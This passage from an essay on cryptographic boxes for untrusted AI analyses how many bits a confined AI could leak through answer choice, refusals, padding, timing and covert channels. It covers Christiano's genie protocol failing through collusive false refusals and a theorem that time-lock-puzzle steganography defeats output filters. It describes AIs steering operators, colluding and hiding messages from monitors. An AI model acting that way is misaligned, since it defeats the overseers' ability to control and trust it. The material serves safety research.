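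The count already includes the arbiter's verdict, so adding another bit for it would count it twice. With a million acceptable answers, the possibility of a refusal adds about a millionth of a bit. In Christiano's original protocol, the final message comes from an AI that has passed the friendliness test, but Hal chooses which AI to submit, so M is the number of different messages that such AIs might send.

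### Repeated runs

Over r runs, the program can send at most r·log₂(M + 1) bits, where M is the largest number of acceptable answers to any one question. This holds even if the key holder bases later questions on earlier answers, because there are still at most (M + 1)ʳ possible sequences of outcomes. A program that gives a one-bit reply every hour could send 8,760 bits in a year, or about 1,100 characters.

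The operator can reduce this leak by shutting the box down permanently after the first refusal. If each question has only one acceptable answer, the program can then choose only when to refuse, if ever. A thousand runs have 1,001 possible outcomes, so the program can send about 10 bits instead of 1,000. But this is practical only for problems the operator is confident the program can solve, since a genuine failure would also end the project.

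Refusals can do harm even when they carry few bits. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* warns that an AI might withhold answers to steer people towards other questions, and eventually towards an unsafe plan. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests running different AIs on problems of varying difficulty to detect one that is holding back, or committing in advance to which question will follow each possible reply. Committing in advance doesn't reduce the number of bits, but it lets the operator examine every possible sequence of questions before the AI can influence which one is followed.

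### Making the answer unique

The simplest way to shrink M is for the evaluator to rewrite the answer in a standard form, under encryption, before the key holder sees it. For the proof in the table, the circuit could turn every ">" into "<" by swapping the two sides, then rename the variables in order of appearance. This rewriting removes all 1,214 bits of choice over notation, but the program can still choose between proofs that use different arguments. If 1,000 such proofs exist, the program can pass about 10 bits by choosing among them.

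To remove that choice too, the key holder can ask for the shortest proof and, if several are equally short, the first in dictionary order. But it is hard to check that the program hasn't skipped a proof that comes earlier in this ordering. Christiano's follow-up post tries to check this with a series of yes/no questions. He imagines a bottled, hostile genie that cares more about being set free in another world than about harming this one. The owner summons a new genie for each question, destroys any that fails to produce a requested proof, and frees any that succeeds.

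1. The owner asks for a proof of length 1, then 2, and so on. A filter checks each proof but tells the owner only whether the genie succeeded.
2. Once a genie succeeds, the owner asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0, and if that fails, with 1.
3. The owner continues in this way until the replies have spelled out the whole proof.

This takes about two questions per bit. Christiano also describes a faster version that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. The owner finds the length by binary search, adds random yes/no constraints until only one proof satisfies them all, and then releases that proof in full. Each constraint rules out about half of the remaining proofs, which removes about one bit of choice.

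Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". A genie can falsely answer no, though it can't fake a yes. If all the genies follow the same plan, they can deny every shorter proof and every wrong beginning until the search reaches the proof they want. M is then as large as it was at the start. One commenter suggests they might do this to release an AI that serves all of their goals. The genies wouldn't need to communicate, because each might predict what the others would do. Christiano argued in defence that no genie would accept destruction to help the others, but conceded that nobody knew how to prove this about a real AI.

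*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes making the program prove its "no" answers too, using interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers a series of questions from a much weaker verifier. The verifier uses random numbers that the prover can't see, so a false claim will almost certainly fail. Any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory has such a proof, however long the solution takes. This includes the claim that no earlier proof exists. The key holder can therefore get a full proof while the program controls only whether to cooperate, which is one bit. The post leaves open how much extra work this would be for the AI, and encryption would slow it further.

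The designer also has to fix the length of the output. Suppose the arbiter ignores spaces at the end of an answer and the key holder can see how many there are. A program with one correct answer could then send 10 bits by adding from 0 to 1,023 spaces. The circuit should therefore always return the same number of ciphertexts and blank out the unused places.

The time taken can leak information in the same way, so Christiano's filter always reports after exactly ten minutes. In an FHE box, the evaluator can't tell when the program has finished, and a fixed circuit always takes the same number of steps. Timing can leak information again if the operator tries to save time by having the key holder decrypt a "finished" flag after each stage. With 1,000 stages, the program could send about 10 bits by choosing when to set the flag.

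### Bills and terminals

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program could leak the data to its owner, for example by encoding them in the bill. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because the owner is supposed to receive it. He reserved the term "covert channel" for paths such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. In a cryptographic box, the answer corresponds to the bill, and the noise corresponds to the load on the computer.

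Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that reducing it to zero would take more far-reaching measures. His solution was to have the customer or a trusted intermediary calculate the bill from prices published by the program's owner, so that the program can only accept or reject the job. A question with a single correct answer works the same way, since the program can't influence which answer is correct.

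Lampson suggested that the operating system could counter covert channels by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity to hide its behaviour. He suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who could tolerate some leakage.

Twelve years later, the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) classed covert channel rates above 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It described rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, since removing such slow channels could be very expensive. It also recommended that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

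These limits are far too loose for a boxed AI. The guideline was written for computers holding classified files, where a slow leak takes a long time to expose a large archive, but an AI trying to persuade someone may need only one letter. One bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, or nearly 11,000 characters. A program that sent its key holder a 1,000-character letter every day would average 0.09 bits per second, which is below even the level for auditing.

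### How many bits are safe?

A reader of *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* asked Terrisse whether the idea was to release so few bits that the AI couldn't use them to destroy the world. The reader tentatively suggested that 2¹⁶ bits might be too few to persuade a person to let the AI out. Terrisse replied that this would be 8,192 characters of ordinary text, which seemed far more than enough. He expected even 256 bits, or 32 characters, to be too many if people outside the box examined them thoroughly. He wouldn't approve of building a superintelligence even in a box with no output, though he thought such a box was better than none.

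Neither of them gave evidence for a particular threshold, but their numbers are useful for comparison. In the earlier CKKS example, the permitted answer was still 229,376 bits after rounding, 3.5 times the amount Terrisse thought excessive. The choice of variable names in a single proof can convey close to his 256 bits.

The comments under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* contain a similar disagreement about a much larger message, a textbook that someone proposed having the AI write on how to build a friendly AI. Christiano said he would be very afraid to allow such a powerful channel. Another commenter doubted that words and diagrams, read slowly from a page, could quickly and reliably take over anyone's mind. The best reply was that the book wouldn't need to, because it could contain a well-hidden mistake that would lead readers who followed it to build an unfriendly AI.

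Christiano has since come to doubt that this kind of box matters much. In a discussion of a bounty for better homomorphic encryption, he wrote that side-channel attacks by an extremely sophisticated AI are unlikely to be an important part of the problem. He expects companies to deploy AI systems widely, so those systems will have plenty of ways to cause trouble well before an AI used in such a restricted way could transform the world. He also thinks that even a tenfold slowdown would probably be unacceptable, and that much less demanding protections against side channels would do more good. This is mainly an argument against spending effort on noise and radiation. He still recommends care in how people use an AI's outputs.

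### What the number of bits leaves out

A bit count measures how many messages a program can choose from, but not what effect they would have. One wrong bit could be catastrophic if an operator is asking whether a new virus is safe to release, while a thousand bits encoded in variable names might do nothing if nobody decodes them. A short message can also trigger something much larger that already exists outside the encryption. For example, 20 bits are enough to tell an accomplice which of a million prepared plans to carry out.

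The number of acceptable answers limits how much worse a hostile choice can be than a random one. Suppose there are M acceptable answers, and one picked at random would cause a disaster with probability p. A program that picks the most dangerous answer can raise that probability to at most M·p, because the risk from the worst answer can't exceed the sum of all M risks. Each extra bit of choice therefore doubles this limit. If p is one in a billion, choosing among 1,000 answers gives a risk of at most one in a million. This assumes that people react to an answer in the same way however the program chose it, and it leaves out the effect of a refusal.

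The limit is useless for the 214 bits of variable names, because multiplying almost any p by 2²¹⁴ gives a number above 1. It also doesn't tell us how large p is. In his follow-up post, Christiano considers the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. In that case, making the answer unique wouldn't help, because even an honest program would return a deadly cure.

If the reply is only a few bits long, the operator doesn't have to estimate p. Christiano trusts a one-bit reply because people can consider both outcomes in advance. They could do the same for a ten-bit reply chosen from a fixed list of 1,024 options, though it would take longer. Nobody could read through the list of options for a 256-bit reply.

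### Can the arbiter look for hidden messages?

An arbiter might also try to filter out any answer that looks harmful or contains a hidden message. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that output filters, which read a language model's answer and decide whether to reject it, can't always work.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These hide a message that anyone can read after a long computation but nobody can read much sooner. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, a product of two secret primes. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide 2¹⁰ by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculate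 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are large and t is huge, the person who sets the puzzle can still find the solution quickly, while everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another.

A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its next word. Ball and colleagues describe an altered model that instead uses a message locked in a puzzle and disguised as random numbers. Its text looks just like the original model's, but someone who knows the original model can recover the numbers from the words, solve the puzzle and read the message. The model and the reader don't need to share a secret.

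The theorem is that for any language model and any prompt, there is an altered model, about as fast as the original, whose answers to harmful prompts no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers to the given prompt. This includes filters that run for longer than the model. The altered model's answers are harmful according to a measure that neither the model nor the filter has access to. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, and may take far longer to compute than either of them runs. To get past every efficient filter, the proof uses a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run, so the hidden message does harm only if someone puts in that much work. A puzzle that is much quicker to solve would be enough to get past one particular filter.

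The theorem still allows an arbiter to check an exact property, such as whether a proof is valid or two numbers multiply to a third. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. The theorem matters when an arbiter has no exact test for whether a plan or a piece of text is dangerous. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), applies the theorem to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues in which one AI suggests experiments and a more powerful AI checks that they are safe. Even the more powerful AI may miss some dangerous experiments. Christiano's friendliness test would avoid the problem only if someone found an exact, checkable property that ruled out harm.

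An arbiter that checks a proof perfectly can still miss a message hidden in the proof's wording. A time-lock puzzle with a 2,048-bit n needs about 4,096 bits for r and n, plus room for the message. The proof in the table has only 1,214 bits to spare, so this puzzle wouldn't fit in a single run. A proof in a unique standard form would have no room for any puzzle. But a program that shares a code with its reader doesn't need a puzzle, and could use all 1,214 bits for its message.
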